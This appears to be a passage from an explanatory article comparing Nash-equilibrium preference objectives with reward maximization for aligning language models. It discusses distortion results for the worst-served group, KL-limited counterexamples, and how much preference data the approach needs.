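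Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. They measured distortion in six overlapping groups and averaged the worst group's figure across runs. This average was 1.08 for their method, 1.28 for an ordinary Nash policy and 1.12 for choosing evenly among the coffees, so for the worst-served group the ordinary Nash policy was worse than no training at all. In a second test, with AI-generated ratings of six answers to one question, the figures were 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash and 1.74 for an even choice.

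The researchers deliberately included some groups whose preferences differed from the average, which gives a group-based method more opportunity to help. Neither test involved training a language model. Personalization also cannot resolve a cycle when a developer wants to give everyone the same answer, as it may for some questions, such as those about a disputed political issue.

### Reasons for a Nash objective that do not need cycles

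The distortion guarantee requires only a policy that no allowed rival beats. It holds even without a cycle, when everyone's preferences are consistent and one response beats every other. The argument from this guarantee therefore depends on users having different preferences, and evidence that cycles are rare wouldn't undermine it.

Gölz and colleagues also find that reward maximization can do much worse when the policy has to stay close to a reference policy. In their example, nearly everyone values response C highly and response A slightly, while a tiny minority values only response B. Most comparisons involve C, and B does slightly better against C than A does, so the fitted scores put B above A. If the reference policy almost never answers C, the limit on KL divergence leaves a choice between A and B, and reward maximization picks B even though nearly everyone prefers A.

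The majority preferences in this example rank C first, A second and B third, with no cycle. In such cases, reward maximization's distortion grows exponentially with $b$, while the Nash policy's distortion stays within its original bound regardless of the reference policy or how often each pair is compared. If the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently, reward maximization's distortion can be unlimited. However, Gölz and colleagues rely on a large mismatch between the sampled responses and the reference policy. They leave open how badly reward maximization can do when the responses come from the reference policy, which is closer to how developers often collect data.

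The Nash policy's robustness to sampling also assumes accurate preference probabilities. In the bound for finite data, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the rarest response's sampling probability. With 1,000 equally common responses, one prompt needs on the order of a million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. A neural network can learn from similar prompts and responses, but the theorem does not cover the errors this introduces.

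Another reason to use the Nash policy is that it still selects the majority favorite when preferences have no cycle but scores fit them poorly, as in Xing's example. Shi and colleagues show that a game whose payoffs are log-odds is also Smith consistent. When preferences fit Bradley-Terry, this game has the same solution as reward maximization without a penalty, so a developer could keep the usual objective's scale and still be protected when the scores don't fit.

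If a majority favorite exists and there is no penalty, any method that reliably finds the favorite gives the same policy as Nash training. Fitting scores to majority verdicts, as Xiao and colleagues proposed, would find it given enough votes. The case for using a game is stronger when a KL limit rules out the favorite, because the equilibrium then takes account of every policy the limit allows.
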